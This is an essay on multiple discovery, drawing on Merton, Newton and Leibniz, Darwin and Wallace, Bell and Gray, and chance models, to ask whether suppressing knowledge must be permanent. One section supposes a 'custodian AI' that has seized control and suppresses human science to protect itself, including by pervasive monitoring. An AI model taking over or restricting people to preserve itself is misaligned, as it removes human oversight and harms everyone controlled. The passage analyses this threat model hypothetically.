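# Multiple independent discovery and whether suppressing knowledge must be permanent

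## What is multiple discovery, and why does it matter for suppressing knowledge?

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. Calculus, natural selection and the telephone are the standard examples. Sociologists and historians of science have collected many more. A common interpretation is that a discovery depends less on the person who makes it than on the state of knowledge at the time, so if one person had not made it, someone else would have.

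People usually bring up multiple discovery when they argue about genius and credit, but it also bears on secrecy. Suppose a scientist finds something dangerous and burns the notes. If discoveries recur, this only delays the knowledge, because another scientist will eventually find the same thing. Anyone who wants it to stay unknown then has to keep watching a great many scientists for as long as people do science. That is a large conclusion to draw from a pattern in the history of science, and reaching it takes several steps.

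### Multiples and singletons

The terms "multiple" and "singleton" come from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who used "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently, at the same time or years apart. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group has made.

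Merton enjoyed acknowledging that others had the idea before him. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein are on a list of people who had already noticed multiples, and Merton traced the main ingredients of the idea back to Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier. On this account the theory of multiples is itself a multiple, though the list doesn't establish that the later people hadn't read the earlier ones.

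That worry about independence applies to the whole subject. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a paper on citation statistics, describes scientists who make similar or identical discoveries without knowing of each other's work. But its category of "simultaneous disruption" also includes cases where several papers by the same authors make up one breakthrough, which are not multiple discoveries. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, treat papers as multiples of one another when each displaces the same earlier paper in later citations. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which they credit separately to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling, all in 1953. Yet Watson and Crick had seen X-ray data from Franklin's laboratory before they built their model. Suppressing that data would also have hindered their work,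 so the pair is poor evidence that a suppressed finding will be rediscovered.

Multiples also differ in their timing. In simultaneous discovery, two or more people reach the result at about the same time. In later rediscovery, as Merton described it, a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery that somebody else made years before. The blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, from an earlier paper of Merton's, that many of the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when Cavendish died, and that other people made them again. Publication doesn't always prevent rediscovery. Merton noted that scientists often publish a finding that nobody notices, and that it enters the science only when someone finds the publication or makes the discovery again.

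Later rediscovery is more informative about suppression than simultaneous discovery, because it resembles the situation a suppressor creates. Someone once had the knowledge, most of the world lacks it, and a stranger finds it again. The time between the two discoveries gives a rough idea of how long a similar secret might last. Simultaneous discovery shows only that several people were close to the same finding at one moment.

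In a 1961 paper, Merton argued that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including apparent singletons (discoveries with one known maker), so the singletons are what need special explanation. One reason to take this seriously is that rivals stop looking once they read about a discovery, so the historical record leaves out rediscoveries that would otherwise have happened. But the claim also turns apparent counterexamples into hidden support, even though a singleton is equally consistent with others being about to make the discovery and with nobody else being close.

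### Preconditions and the rediscovery rate

A discovery's preconditions are the earlier knowledge, tools, materials and interests without which it could not happen, and they must all be present at once. The can opener, for example, required cans, steel hard enough to cut a lid, a workshop that could shape the steel, and some knowledge of levers and blades. It also required people who had cans at home and wanted an easier way to open them.

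Merton's version of the hypothesis has the same structure. He held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators focus on the problem, either because society needs an answer or because the science itself has raised the question. Social need alone is not enough. *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates this with Newton's theory of the Moon's motion, which bore on the problem of finding longitude at sea. Seventeenth-century England badly wanted a solution, but the theory had to wait for the mechanics of Newton's *Principia*, and even then the accuracy of astronomical measurements limited it.

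Preconditions determine whether a discovery is possible. How soon it is likely to come depends on the rediscovery rate, which is the chance per year that someone else independently makes a discovery that is missing, withheld or erased. If that rate were one in ten, for illustration, a secret could be rediscovered next year, but it would have a slightly better than even chance of lasting six years and about a one in eight chance of lasting twenty.

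The rate changes over time. It is zero while any precondition is missing, tends to climb as tools get cheaper and more people take up the problem, and can fall again if they lose interest. It can also be low for one idea and high for a closely related one. Merton held that if a genius's discoveries had stayed unknown, they would eventually have been made again, but by "an aggregate of scientists" instead of one successor. If he was right, someone who confiscated a great scientist's entire output would face many rediscoverers, each finding a different piece at a different rate.

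### Withholding, banning and erasing

Suppression means stopping people from finding, keeping or using a piece of knowledge. The word covers quite different activities that are easy to confuse. An example that helps separate them is a chemist who discovers a cheap way to make a powerful explosive.

The chemist might withhold the finding, which means keeping it secret while others remain free to look for it. This is the mildest measure available, and it falls short of suppression proper because the search continues. The rediscovery rate therefore stays about the same. Cavendish's unpublished papers had the same effect, though he had no such plan.

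A government might instead forbid research on explosives of that type. If the ban succeeds, fewer people do that research, and the rate of discovery drops. Merton feared that funding agencies would cause a similar effect by accident. They were anxious to avoid "wasteful duplication" in research, and he warned them that if they kept reducing the number of scientists on a problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". His warning also implies that a ban could cause a delay without reaching every researcher, although nobody could tell the funders, or a censor, how far the number would have to fall.

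Erasing is the most ambitious of these measures because the explosive is already known. Someone has to destroy the papers and also deal with the chemists. Part of what the chemists know is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and personal contact and never fully write down. Burning a library leaves that skill intact in everyone who has it. But if the skilled people die or scatter before they train successors, the surviving books may not be enough to do the work from. People may also remember that something was possible long after they have forgotten how to do it, which gives anyone trying to rediscover it an advantage over the original discoverer.

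### The custodian AI

The most demanding version of the problem involves a custodian AI, a hypothetical AI that has taken control, keeps humans alive and restricts what they may do in order to protect itself. Such an AI might see humans as a threat even after overpowering them. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk from an AI safety research institute, argues that a capable system pursuing almost any goal will tend to treat whatever could interfere with that goal as a threat, even without a survival instinct. Human science is a plausible source of interference because, as Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?*, people who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might build a second. The second could be more dangerous to the custodian than the people who built it. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that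 improved AIs threaten their unimproved originals in the way that smarter-than-human AIs threaten humans. Whether an AI in this position would keep humans alive is disputed. Soares thinks it would find killing everyone easier than monitoring them, while *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points to humans and bees as a case where the far stronger species has good reason to keep the weaker one flourishing. Even for a reader who thinks a custodian will never exist, the hypothetical helps isolate how much an enforcer would have to do if it had power to spare but could never safely stop.

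### The argument in three steps

The case for permanent suppression runs as follows.

1. Ideas recur once their preconditions exist.
2. A single act of suppression therefore wears off.
3. Lasting suppression must therefore be continuous, and must cover many people and fields.

The main doubt about the first step comes from Merton, himself one of the strongest believers in multiples. He wrote that the "inevitability" of a discovery holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. A longer list of multiples wouldn't help, because it would still include only successes. Critics add that the account fits some discoveries much better than others. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports their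 complaint that it overlooks the "art" of science and the particular education, focus and passion that individuals bring to their work, and that it doesn't explain singletons. If some ideas do depend on an unusual person or accident, then many ideas recur but not all, and it would matter a good deal to a suppressor whether the dangerous ones do.

Even if the first step holds, the second does not specify how long suppression lasts. A secret kept for three years and one kept for three centuries both eventually wear off, but for most human purposes the longer one was a success. A custodian AI with no time horizon could not treat it as one. The second step also assumes that suppression leaves the preconditions for rediscovery in place. That is a fair assumption when a chemist hides a notebook. It is much less safe when suppression closes the laboratories, breaks up the only group with the tacit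 knowledge, or makes a subject so disreputable that nobody enters it for generations. Such acts remove some of the preconditions along with the idea, so the rediscovery rate may stay close to zero for a long time without anyone guarding the secret. It is therefore uncertain whether the rate recovers, and how fast.

The third step depends on coverage, the share of would-be rediscoveries that an enforcer detects and stops in time. If the rate of rediscovery stays above zero and the enforcer wants the knowledge gone for good, it follows fairly directly that some enforcement must continue, but not that it must be broad. To suppress an idea that any competent person could reach from several directions with ordinary equipment, an enforcer would have to watch a large part of science. Other discoveries may be reachable only through a bottleneck, such as a scarce material or a very large machine,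 and an enforcer who controlled it could get high coverage while leaving almost everyone alone. The main doubt about the third step is therefore how many dangerous ideas have such a bottleneck, and whether it stays narrow as technology improves.

Some enforcers may be able to suppress knowledge continuously and widely without using many resources. Soares considers pervasive monitoring the hard option for an AI, partly because the humans would constantly try to subvert it. A commenter on the same essay replied that several superintelligent AI police for every living human would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep the humans alive.

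## How independent were the discoveries of calculus, natural selection and the telephone?

Calculus, natural selection and the telephone each have two famous discoverers, and in each case someone has accused one of the two of copying. Whether the accusations are true matters to anyone trying to suppress a discovery. Keeping Newton's papers secret would have kept calculus from Leibniz if he took it from them, but would have made no difference if he worked it out alone.

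### Calculus

Calculus is the mathematics of changing quantities. It gives a general method for finding the slope of a curve at a point and another for finding the area under the curve, and its central fact is that each method undoes the other. By the 1660s mathematicians had many of the parts. Descartes and Fermat had shown how to describe curves by equations, and several people could find slopes or areas for particular curves. René François de Sluse developed a way of finding tangents between 1655 and 1660, and Nicolaus Mercator published an infinite series for the hyperbola in 1668 (Knobloch 2016, *Originalität, Priorität und Reputation*).

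Newton had the decisive ideas for calculus in 1665 and 1666 but published almost nothing about them for decades. He sent a paper on infinite series, *De analysi*, to John Collins at the Royal Society in 1669, but it was not printed until 1711. A longer treatise of 1670–71 came out in 1736, nine years after his death. In 1693 John Wallis printed a comparison of the two methods, which Newton had supplied. Newton first published on the subject himself in 1704, in an appendix to the *Opticks*.

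Leibniz had trained as a lawyer and came to advanced mathematics late. On a visit to London in early 1673, he told members of the Royal Society how he had used differences to sum certain series, and John Pell pointed out that the method was well known in England and had been in print since 1670. Newton's supporters still remembered this embarrassment decades later. Yet in four manuscripts dated between 25 October and 11 November 1675, Leibniz set out the differential and integral calculus, including the *d* and the integral sign that mathematicians still use. He published the differential calculus in October 1684 and began publishing the integral calculus in 1686.

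The case that Leibniz copied Newton rests largely on what Leibniz saw in 1676, which is too late to have been his source. Newton wrote two letters for Leibniz that year and sent them through Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary. The first reached Leibniz on 24 August 1676, in a copy full of errors. The second arrived on 1 July 1677. In it Newton hid the foundation of his method in an anagram, a string of letters and numbers recording how often each letter occurs in a Latin sentence. Newton decoded the anagram for Leibniz in 1693. The sentence was only a statement of the problem of finding rates of flow from an equation containing flowing quantities, and vice versa, with no explanation of how to solve it. Knobloch judges that Leibniz could have learned nothing useful from the anagram, or even from the plain sentence.

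Leibniz also visited London in October 1676, and Collins let him read some of Newton's papers. He copied the passages of *De analysi* on infinite series but skipped those on infinitely small quantities, because they held nothing new for him. This is consistent with his having developed his own calculus a year earlier. However, their work was no longer fully separate after 1676, at least on series.

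The charge of plagiarism grew partly out of mistakes about these dates. In 1695 Wallis wrongly wrote that Newton had explained the method of fluxions to Leibniz in the letters of 1676. A later misprint in Wallis's edition dated the first letter a month too early, and Newton repeated the error. Leibniz therefore appeared to have had the letter for weeks before replying, when he had answered within days. Historians now think that Newton discovered calculus first and that Leibniz discovered it independently, according to Cambridge University Press's (1980) description of Rupert Hall's history of the quarrel.

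Whether the two men found the same thing is a harder question. Take the curve *y* = *x*². Newton imagined *x* and *y* as growing over time and called their speeds fluxions, which he later wrote as *ẋ* and *ẏ*. In a very short moment *o*, *x* grows by *ẋo* and *y* grows by *ẏo*. Putting the new values into the equation gives:

*y* + *ẏo* = *x*² + 2*xẋo* + *ẋ*²*o*²

Subtracting *y* = *x*² and dividing by *o* leaves *ẏ* = 2*xẋ* + *ẋ*²*o*. The last term vanishes as *o* shrinks to zero, so the slope, *ẏ*/*ẋ*, is 2*x*.

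Leibniz had no need of time or speed. He worked with differentials, which are infinitely small differences between neighboring values:

*dy* = (*x* + *dx*)² − *x*² = 2*x dx* + (*dx*)²

The last term is negligible beside the one before it, so *dy*/*dx* = 2*x*.

The two methods give the same answer through nearly the same algebra, but the underlying ideas differ, and Knobloch calls the two versions fundamentally different. Each man also produced several versions over the years, according to the Edward Worth Library's *Newton and Leibniz*, and Newton moved from fluxions to "first and ultimate ratios", the ratios that quantities approach as they start to appear or are about to vanish. *Excursus into the History of Calculus*, which compares what the two men chose to publish, finds that Leibniz based his calculus on the structure of a curve "in the small".

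Historians of ideas can reasonably count Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus as two discoveries. But a censor who feared what people could do with calculus would have to treat them as one, because both versions solve the same problems. A ban that named only fluxions, Newton's version, would not have covered Leibniz's.

### Natural selection

Natural selection follows from a few premises that are easy to state. Living things produce more offspring than can survive. The offspring vary, and they pass on some of their differences. Those whose differences help them survive leave more descendants, so over many generations the population changes. Thomas Malthus made the first premise persuasive with his 1798 essay on population, which argued that human numbers tend to outrun the food supply. The rest of the argument required wide knowledge of how plants and animals vary and a belief that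 the Earth was old enough for slow change to add up, both of which many naturalists had by the 1830s.

Darwin read Malthus in the autumn of 1838 and wrote the core idea of natural selection in a notebook. He drafted a short sketch in 1842 and a long essay in 1844, and left his wife instructions to have it published if he died. He then spent fourteen years on other work and on gathering evidence.

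Alfred Russel Wallace, a professional specimen collector, was interested in the origin of species before he had any contact with Darwin. An account from the Australian National University quotes a letter he wrote before his voyage to the Amazon, in which he hoped to study one family of animals thoroughly "with a view to the theory of the origin of species". He thought of natural selection in February 1858, during a bout of malaria in the Moluccas, in what is now Indonesia. Escobar (2008), in *Uma Carta que mudou a história*, writes that Wallace wrote the theory down once his fever fell and sent it to Darwin, not knowing that Darwin had the same one.

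Wallace's essay reached Darwin in June 1858. The American Museum of Natural History's *At Last* reports that Wallace had even used the same passage of Malthus that Darwin had cited in his notebook nearly twenty years before. Darwin told the geologist Charles Lyell that even with the 1842 sketch in front of him, Wallace could not have written a better short abstract of it. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged for the Linnean Society to hear both men's work on 1 July. The introduction to the papers, quoted in CDU eBooks' *Darwin and Wallace papers*, says that the two had conceived the theory "independently and unknown to one another". Lyell and Hooker, who wrote the introduction, were Darwin's friends, but calling the discoveries independent helped Wallace at least as much as Darwin.

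Darwin and Wallace had been writing to each other, so "unknown to one another" is a little too strong. In a May 1857 letter quoted in Darwin Then and Now's *Parallel Natural Selection Theories*, Darwin told Wallace that "we have thought much alike" and had reached similar conclusions to some extent. Wallace therefore knew that a naturalist he admired took the problem seriously and was making progress on it, but he did not know the mechanism. This matters for secrecy because a person can keep an idea back and still encourage somebody else to look for it.

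Some writers have suspected that Darwin, who discovered natural selection first, took material from Wallace's essay and hid how early it had arrived. The date Wallace posted it matters because an earlier one would have given Darwin more time to copy. Smith, in *Did Wallace's Ternate essay and letter on natural selection come as a reply...*, concludes that Wallace was very likely not answering something Darwin had written to him in December 1857, but also notes that nobody has solid evidence of misappropriation. Even if Darwin borrowed some details in 1858, Wallace would still have reached natural selection on his own, and so would Darwin, whose own essay was fourteen years old by then.

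Darwin and Wallace also had predecessors. In a paper read to the Royal Society in 1813 and printed in 1818, the physician William Charles Wells argued that people who happened to resist their region's diseases would multiply while the others declined, and that this could explain differences in skin color. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, applied a similar principle to species in general in 1831, mostly in the appendix to a book about growing timber for warships. Few people noticed either work. Matthew claimed priority in a gardening magazine in 1860, after *On the Origin of Species* came out. Darwin conceded that Matthew had anticipated him, said he had not known of the book, and acknowledged both Matthew and Wells in later editions of *Origin*.

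Neither Wells nor Matthew developed the idea of natural selection as far as Darwin or Wallace did, and Wells applied it only to human beings. But if all four count as discoverers, Wells had the idea by 1813, Matthew by 1831, Darwin in 1838 and Wallace in 1858, with gaps of eighteen, seven and twenty years. Publication had done little to spread the idea, so Darwin was in much the same position as if Wells and Matthew had kept it to themselves.

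Malthus's book is the obvious target for a censor trying to interrupt this sequence, since Wallace later wrote that without Malthus "I should probably not have hit upon the theory". But the censor would have needed extraordinary foresight to see a book about human poverty as a danger to the doctrine of fixed species, and by 1838 it had been in circulation for forty years.

### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both came to the telephone while trying to improve the telegraph. In 1872 the telegraph company Western Union adopted a system that could send two messages along one wire at the same time, one in each direction, and anyone who could send more stood to become rich. Both men tried to do this by giving each message its own musical pitch, which brought them close to the telephone because a voice is a mixture of pitches. Any good electrical workshop had the materials,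 and Hermann von Helmholtz had already published his experiments with electrically driven tuning forks.

*Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) follows Gray and Bell almost month by month. Gray was a professional inventor. Early in 1874 he found his nephew in the bathroom, taking electric shocks from a zinc tub for fun, and noticed that the boy's hand rubbing on the metal hummed at the same pitch as a vibrating reed in the circuit. By May he was demonstrating tone transmission to telegraph experts in three cities. He saw that a voice might be sent the same way, but experts told him this had no practical use, and he went back to the telegraph.

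Bell, who taught elocution and worked with the deaf, heard about Gray's experiments late in the spring of 1874 and at once sped up his own. According to Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy*, he first described turning sound waves into matching waves of electric current on 23 November 1874. On 2 June 1875 his assistant, Thomas Watson, plucked a reed on one instrument, and Bell heard its overtones as well as its main note on another. He realized that a wire could carry something as complicated as speech. By 1 July the two were transmitting vocal sounds, though not intelligible words.

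Gray knew roughly what Bell was doing. In October 1875 he wrote to his patent attorney that Bell seemed to be putting all his energy into a "talking telegraph" with no commercial value. Later that month Gray saw two boys playing with cans joined by a string and understood how to build such a device himself, but he waited more than three months to act on the idea.

Bell and Gray worked less independently than the discoverers of calculus and natural selection. Leibniz developed his calculus before he saw any of Newton's methods, and Wallace knew only that Darwin was interested in the subject. But Bell and Gray each knew what the other was attempting and suspected the other of spying, and Gray's public demonstrations made Bell work faster.

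On 14 February 1876 the Patent Office received Bell's patent application and, later that day, a caveat from Gray, which was a notice of an unfinished invention. The shared date is less remarkable than it looks, because Gray was in Washington on other patent business and Bell had finished his specification a month earlier. Gray could still have contested the application, but he dropped the matter on the advice of his attorney and his financial backer.

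The dispute over copying concerns one component, the liquid transmitter. In Gray's caveat, reproduced in *Exhibit 2*, a person speaks into a chamber closed by a thin diaphragm. A metal rod hangs from the diaphragm into a vessel of water, with its tip just short of an electrode at the bottom. The voice shakes the diaphragm, which changes the gap between rod and electrode, and so changes the electrical resistance and the current. Most of Bell's application described an induction instrument, in which a vibrating piece of iron near an electromagnet generates the varying current, but it also included a paragraph on a wire dipping into mercury "or some other liquid". On 10 March, three days after receiving the patent, Bell spoke to Watson over a liquid transmitter, the kind of device Gray had described weeks earlier, and Watson made out the words.

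Bell's opponents alleged that a patent examiner had leaked the caveat and that Bell's side had then slipped the paragraph into an application already on file. In *Who Invented the Telephone?*, a history of the patent litigation, Beauchamp (2010) rates the evidence of wrongdoing as anything from very weak to fairly plausible. The examiner owed one of Bell's lawyers a lot of money. The paragraph was missing from a draft that Bell had given to George Brown, a Toronto publisher, for use in a British patent.

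In 1888, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority rejected the charge (*United States Reports, Volume 126*). The justices noted that the draft differed from the application in more than thirty other places, so it was probably an earlier version. They also cited a letter of 4 May 1875 as proof that Bell was thinking about variable resistance well before Gray saw the boys with their cans. The Court divided four to three, over Daniel Drawbaugh rather than Gray. The dissenters believed that Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, had made a talking telephone by 1869, and they expressed no opinion on the other issues.

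Marquette University's *Marquette professor settles 144-year controversy on invention of the telephone* (2020) is more confident than the evidence allows. It reports that physicist Benjamin Brown found a letter from Bell's fiancée, dated 17 January 1876, confirming that Bell had filled a gap in his application with a liquid transmitter. If Brown reads the letter correctly, Bell could not have copied the idea from Gray's caveat, which did not yet exist. But the announcement also says that Bell had the idea 30 days before Gray. That is true only if Gray thought of it in February, when he drew it, but Hounshell dates Gray's idea to the previous October. Hounshell also leaves open how and when the disputed paragraph got into Bell's application. Some later writers pass over the dispute. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), for example, calls Gray an independent inventor.

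Even if Bell's side did steal the paragraph, Bell already had the induction instrument from the summer of 1875, months before the caveat. The first commercial telephones, in 1877, were improved versions of it. Invention & Technology describes the liquid transmitter as a way of confirming Bell's theory that was too awkward for regular use. Beauchamp cites experiments at the Smithsonian in the 1960s in which neither man's liquid design worked well enough to be practical. So the copying charge, if true, would count against Bell's honesty and the patent's validity far more than against the claim that he could have reached a telephone without Gray.

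Philipp Reis, a German schoolmaster, built and publicized a device in the early 1860s that he called a telephone. It worked by making and breaking a circuit, which transmits the pitch of a sound but loses the finer detail that makes speech intelligible. With a slight adjustment and very careful handling, the current became continuous and the device could transmit speech. Antonio Meucci, an Italian-born machinist, said that he had made a speaking telegraph in Havana around 1849. He filed a patent caveat in 1871 but never a full application because, he said, a ferry explosion had left him an invalid.

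Reis's work was public and well documented, so the only doubt is how much he achieved. Meucci's claim is harder to assess, because it became prominent when Bell's business rivals were looking for earlier inventors who could break the patent. They found several claimants, including a doctor who said he had heard frogs over a wire in Wisconsin in 1851. Courts rejected all of these claims. The rulings don't prove that every claim was false, but claims made for a lawsuit are poor evidence of how often people independently invented the same thing.

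### How long did holding back an idea keep it from others?

Newton developed calculus in 1665–66, about ten years before Leibniz did in 1675, and the public could not read a version of it for another nine years. Darwin thought of natural selection in the autumn of 1838, nearly twenty years before Wallace did in February 1858, and the idea became public within another five months. These are long delays, and a government might well be satisfied with hiding a weapon for twenty years.

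The gaps of ten years for calculus and twenty for natural selection are also a doubtful guide to how long other secrets would last. Both cases are famous because somebody found the idea again, so the gaps cannot serve as averages for ideas in general. Newton and Darwin also at most withheld their ideas, rather than suppressing them. Newton let Collins have a paper, Darwin told friends about his theory, and neither discouraged other people from working on the problem, so all the preconditions for rediscovery remained in place. An active suppressor might have delayed rediscovery longer, but only by interfering with people who had no connection to the original discoverer.

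An enforcer trying to prevent these discoveries would have struggled to know whom to stop. In early 1673 Leibniz was a newcomer who had not read the recent mathematical literature. Wallace was collecting specimens on the other side of the world. Bell, by Hounshell's account, had almost no mechanical skill. An enforcer who watched only the leading mathematicians, naturalists and telegraph engineers could have missed all three. Bell would have been the easiest to stop because he needed money, apparatus and a skilled instrument maker, while Leibniz needed little more than books and paper.

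The telephone also shows that a near tie can be misleading. Bell and Gray both filed at the Patent Office on the same day, but stopping Bell could still have delayed the telephone. Gray had the idea in October and put it aside, then gave it up again in February when his backer objected. In November 1876, in a remark quoted in IEEE's *Alexander Graham Bell*, he was still calling Bell's invention a beautiful toy "of no commercial value". Without Bell, an expert would have had a workable design but seen no reason to build it, and nobody knows how long that would have lasted.

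## Do long lists of multiple discoveries show that discoveries are inevitable?

Three famous cases cannot show how often discoveries recur, so researchers collected as many as they could find. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber wrote about multiple discoveries in *The Superorganic* (1917). Five years later, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148, each made independently by two or more people at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a short summary of their paper, they argued that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, do not depend on any one inventor, and cannot be known in advance. Merton collected 264 cases. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later found 1,434 in a decade of searching by hand, which Li and colleagues call the largest collection to date.

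In 1963 Merton wrote that sociologists had firmly accepted the hypothesis. But a list of multiples doesn't show how common multiples are. The 148 cases could be most of the important discoveries of their time or a tiny share of them. Finding out would also require counting the singletons and the ideas that somebody could have found but nobody did. Counting the singletons would be tedious, and the missed ideas can't be counted directly.

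### Are singletons only multiples that publication cut short?

Merton got around the missing count by claiming that even singletons are in principle multiples. He pointed out, for example, that other people rediscovered many of Cavendish's unknown results.

The Cavendish case is better evidence than an ordinary entry on a list. Ogburn and Thomas started from discoveries they already knew had recurred. Cavendish's papers contain one person's results, whether or not anyone found them again, so a historian could in principle work out what share others rediscovered and how long it took. Knowing that others rediscovered "many" of them is not enough to determine that share. The historian would probably also overestimate it, because an old note is easiest to recognize as a discovery when it matches later science, and a true result that nobody found again might look like just an odd page of figures.

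Merton also used scientists' behavior as evidence, arguing that they worry about priority because they think somebody else is about to make the same discovery. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Merton's 1963 paper described scientists hiding their early work and publishing too soon. It cited a survey of eminent American scientists in which rivalry ranked second only to curiosity as a motive for work. Merton and Elinor Barber also found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although Freud's biographer said the subject had merely bored him.

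Scientists often know what their rivals are doing, so their worry about being beaten to a discovery is some evidence that someone else would make it. But this evidence mainly concerns problems that many people are working on, because a person working on a question that interests nobody else has little reason to worry.

Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, describes a conjecture about coloring the lines of a network. Fiorini and Wilson proposed it in 1977, and Fisk proposed it at about the same time. Whitty finds this coincidence unsurprising because so many mathematicians were then working on coloring problems. Only Tom Fowler proved the conjecture, in his 1998 doctoral thesis, with difficult methods that only a small and well-coordinated group used. Whitty thinks a second proof that year was very unlikely. Merton could still hold that someone else would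 have proved it eventually, but without predicting when.

### Chance as a rival explanation

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), and later Simonton explained multiples as the product of chance. Suppose that 1,000 people work on a problem independently, and that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving it. On average, one person will succeed, but the chance that all 1,000 fail is about 37% (0.999^1,000). Sometimes two or three people succeed, which makes the discovery a multiple.

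When many people try and each rarely succeeds, the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number is *m*, the share of ideas with exactly *k* discoverers is

*e*⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ / *k*!

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. The formula needs only one number, *m*, and a list of multiples is enough to estimate it. Doublets, which have two discoverers, should make up *e*⁻ᵐ*m*²/2 of all ideas. Triplets, which have three, should make up *e*⁻ᵐ*m*³/6. Dividing triplets by doublets leaves *m*/3, so *m* is three times the ratio of triplets to doublets.

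In a hypothetical list with 180 doublets and 60 triplets, the ratio of triplets to doublets is one third, so *m* is 1. The formula then gives the number of ideas that the list leaves out. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a list with 180 doublets and 30 triplets, which makes *m* one half.

| Discoverers | Number of ideas, given 60 triplets | Number of ideas, given 30 triplets |
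|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 1,440 |
| One | 360 | 720 |
| Two | 180 | 180 |
| Three | 60 | 30 |
| Four or more | about 19 | about 4 |

A long list of multiples does not show that discoveries are inevitable. The 60-triplet example produced more than 250 multiples, yet people missed 360 ideas, more than a third of the total, and 58% of the ideas they did find had only one discoverer. The missed ideas were no harder than the rest, but everyone who tried them happened to fail.

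The estimate is also fragile. Removing 30 triplets quadruples the estimated number of missed ideas, and historians could easily disagree about whether 30 people deserve credit as third discoverers.

In Price and Simonton's account, as in Merton's, a singleton may differ from a multiple only by luck. Unlike Merton's, their account doesn't guarantee that anyone will succeed by a given date. Merton came close to this view when he warned funders against cutting the number of scientists on a problem. In the example of 1,000 people, halving their number raises the chance that nobody succeeds from 37% to 61%.

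The chance of failure falls as more people try, to 14% with 2,000 people and below 1% with 5,000. So chance means that a discovery is not strictly inevitable over a fixed period, but someone will almost certainly succeed if enough people keep trying and the problem gets no harder. The first step of the case for permanent suppression requires only this near-certainty, though it does depend on people continuing to try.

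### Do the lists fit the model?

The recorded cases don't fit a simple Poisson distribution well. Li and colleagues examined Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and 624 cases that they identified in modern research papers with the help of a language model. In all four collections, ideas with many discoverers were more common than the distribution predicts.

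One possible reason is that some ideas are much easier to find than others, which would make the calculation from doublets and triplets misleading. Suppose there are 900 hard ideas, with an average of 0.2 discoverers each, and 100 easy ones, with an average of two. They would produce about 42 doublets and 19 triplets, most of them from the easy ideas. Someone who had only the list would estimate *m* at about 1.4 and conclude that people had missed a quarter of the ideas, when in fact they had missed three quarters, nearly all of them hard. Someone trying to suppress a dangerous idea would badly want to know whether it was one of the hard ones, and the list would be little help.

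Another possible reason is that discoverers influence one another. An exciting result can draw more people to a subject. Li and colleagues describe the multiples in these collections as "not independent".

Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and say that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect only "how and when" they happen. Their data cannot establish this, because every collection of discoveries leaves out the ideas that everyone missed. The pattern is good evidence against the simplest chance model, but it is not good evidence that somebody always succeeds.

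In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner tested the lists by comparing the historical distribution of multiples with theories of scientific change. Simonton answered in 1986 with an analysis of their model, and Lemley cites their paper as a more skeptical reading of the history. Even a perfect fit between a theory and the distribution would not have settled the dispute over inevitability, because different processes can produce similar counts. For example, news of a discovery makes some rivals give up and attracts others, and these effects could partly cancel out, leaving a distribution that looks like pure chance.

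### When are two discoveries the same?

The counts also depend on someone deciding which discoveries are the same. Conservation of energy, the law that energy can change form but cannot be created or destroyed, is a standard example of a multiple, with James Joule, Julius Robert Mayer and Hermann von Helmholtz among its discoverers. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn concluded that it was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". In the passage, which Whitty quotes, Kuhn saw instead a rapid and often disorderly appearance of the experiments and concepts that scientists soon combined into the theory.

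The historian Yehuda Elkana also questioned the energy case. The economists Jacob Schmookler and Don Patinkin and the historian of technology Edward Constant complained more broadly that people who compile lists are too quick to call two things the same. Vague descriptions make multiples easier to find. For example, Lemley cites a history of the steamboat that covers eight inventors, but a particular arrangement of boiler, engine and paddles might have had only one.

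If Kuhn is right, the energy case is weaker evidence that whole theories recur, but the theory would not have been easy to suppress. No single person had all of it at first, so a censor would have had to recognize the parts as dangerous while they were scattered among people working on different things.

Mathematics allows a stricter test of whether two discoveries are the same, because both may turn out to be the same equation. *Re-inventing Willis*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, traces one such result through several fields. In the 1920s the statistician Udny Yule wanted to explain why a few biological genera contain many species while most contain only a few. In Yule's model, every species has the same chance of producing another, so large genera grow fastest. Herbert Simon later modeled how often words appear in a book. In his model, the next word has a small chance of being one the writer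 has not yet used. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, and the most common words are the most likely to recur.

Replacing "word" with "species" and "distinct word" with "genus" turns Simon's model into a slightly modified version of Yule's, and the formulas match exactly. Simkin and Roychowdhury don't count David Champernowne's model of incomes as a rediscovery. It produces a similar curve, but they call the model "similar, but not identical". They do count the network model that Barabási and Albert published in 1999 as a rediscovery of Simon's, under the new name "preferential attachment".

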